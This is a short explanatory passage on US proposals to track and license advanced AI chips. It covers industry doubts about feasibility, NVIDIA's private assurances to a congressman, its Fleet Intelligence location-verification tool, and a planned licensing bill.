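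The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't confirm his account.

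On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach the Chip Security Act and related bills to the annual defence bill.

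Tracking would show the government that a chip had gone missing but wouldn't turn the chip off. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. A smuggler could avoid this check by keeping the chip off the network, so the licence would also need a budget or a lease that runs out.
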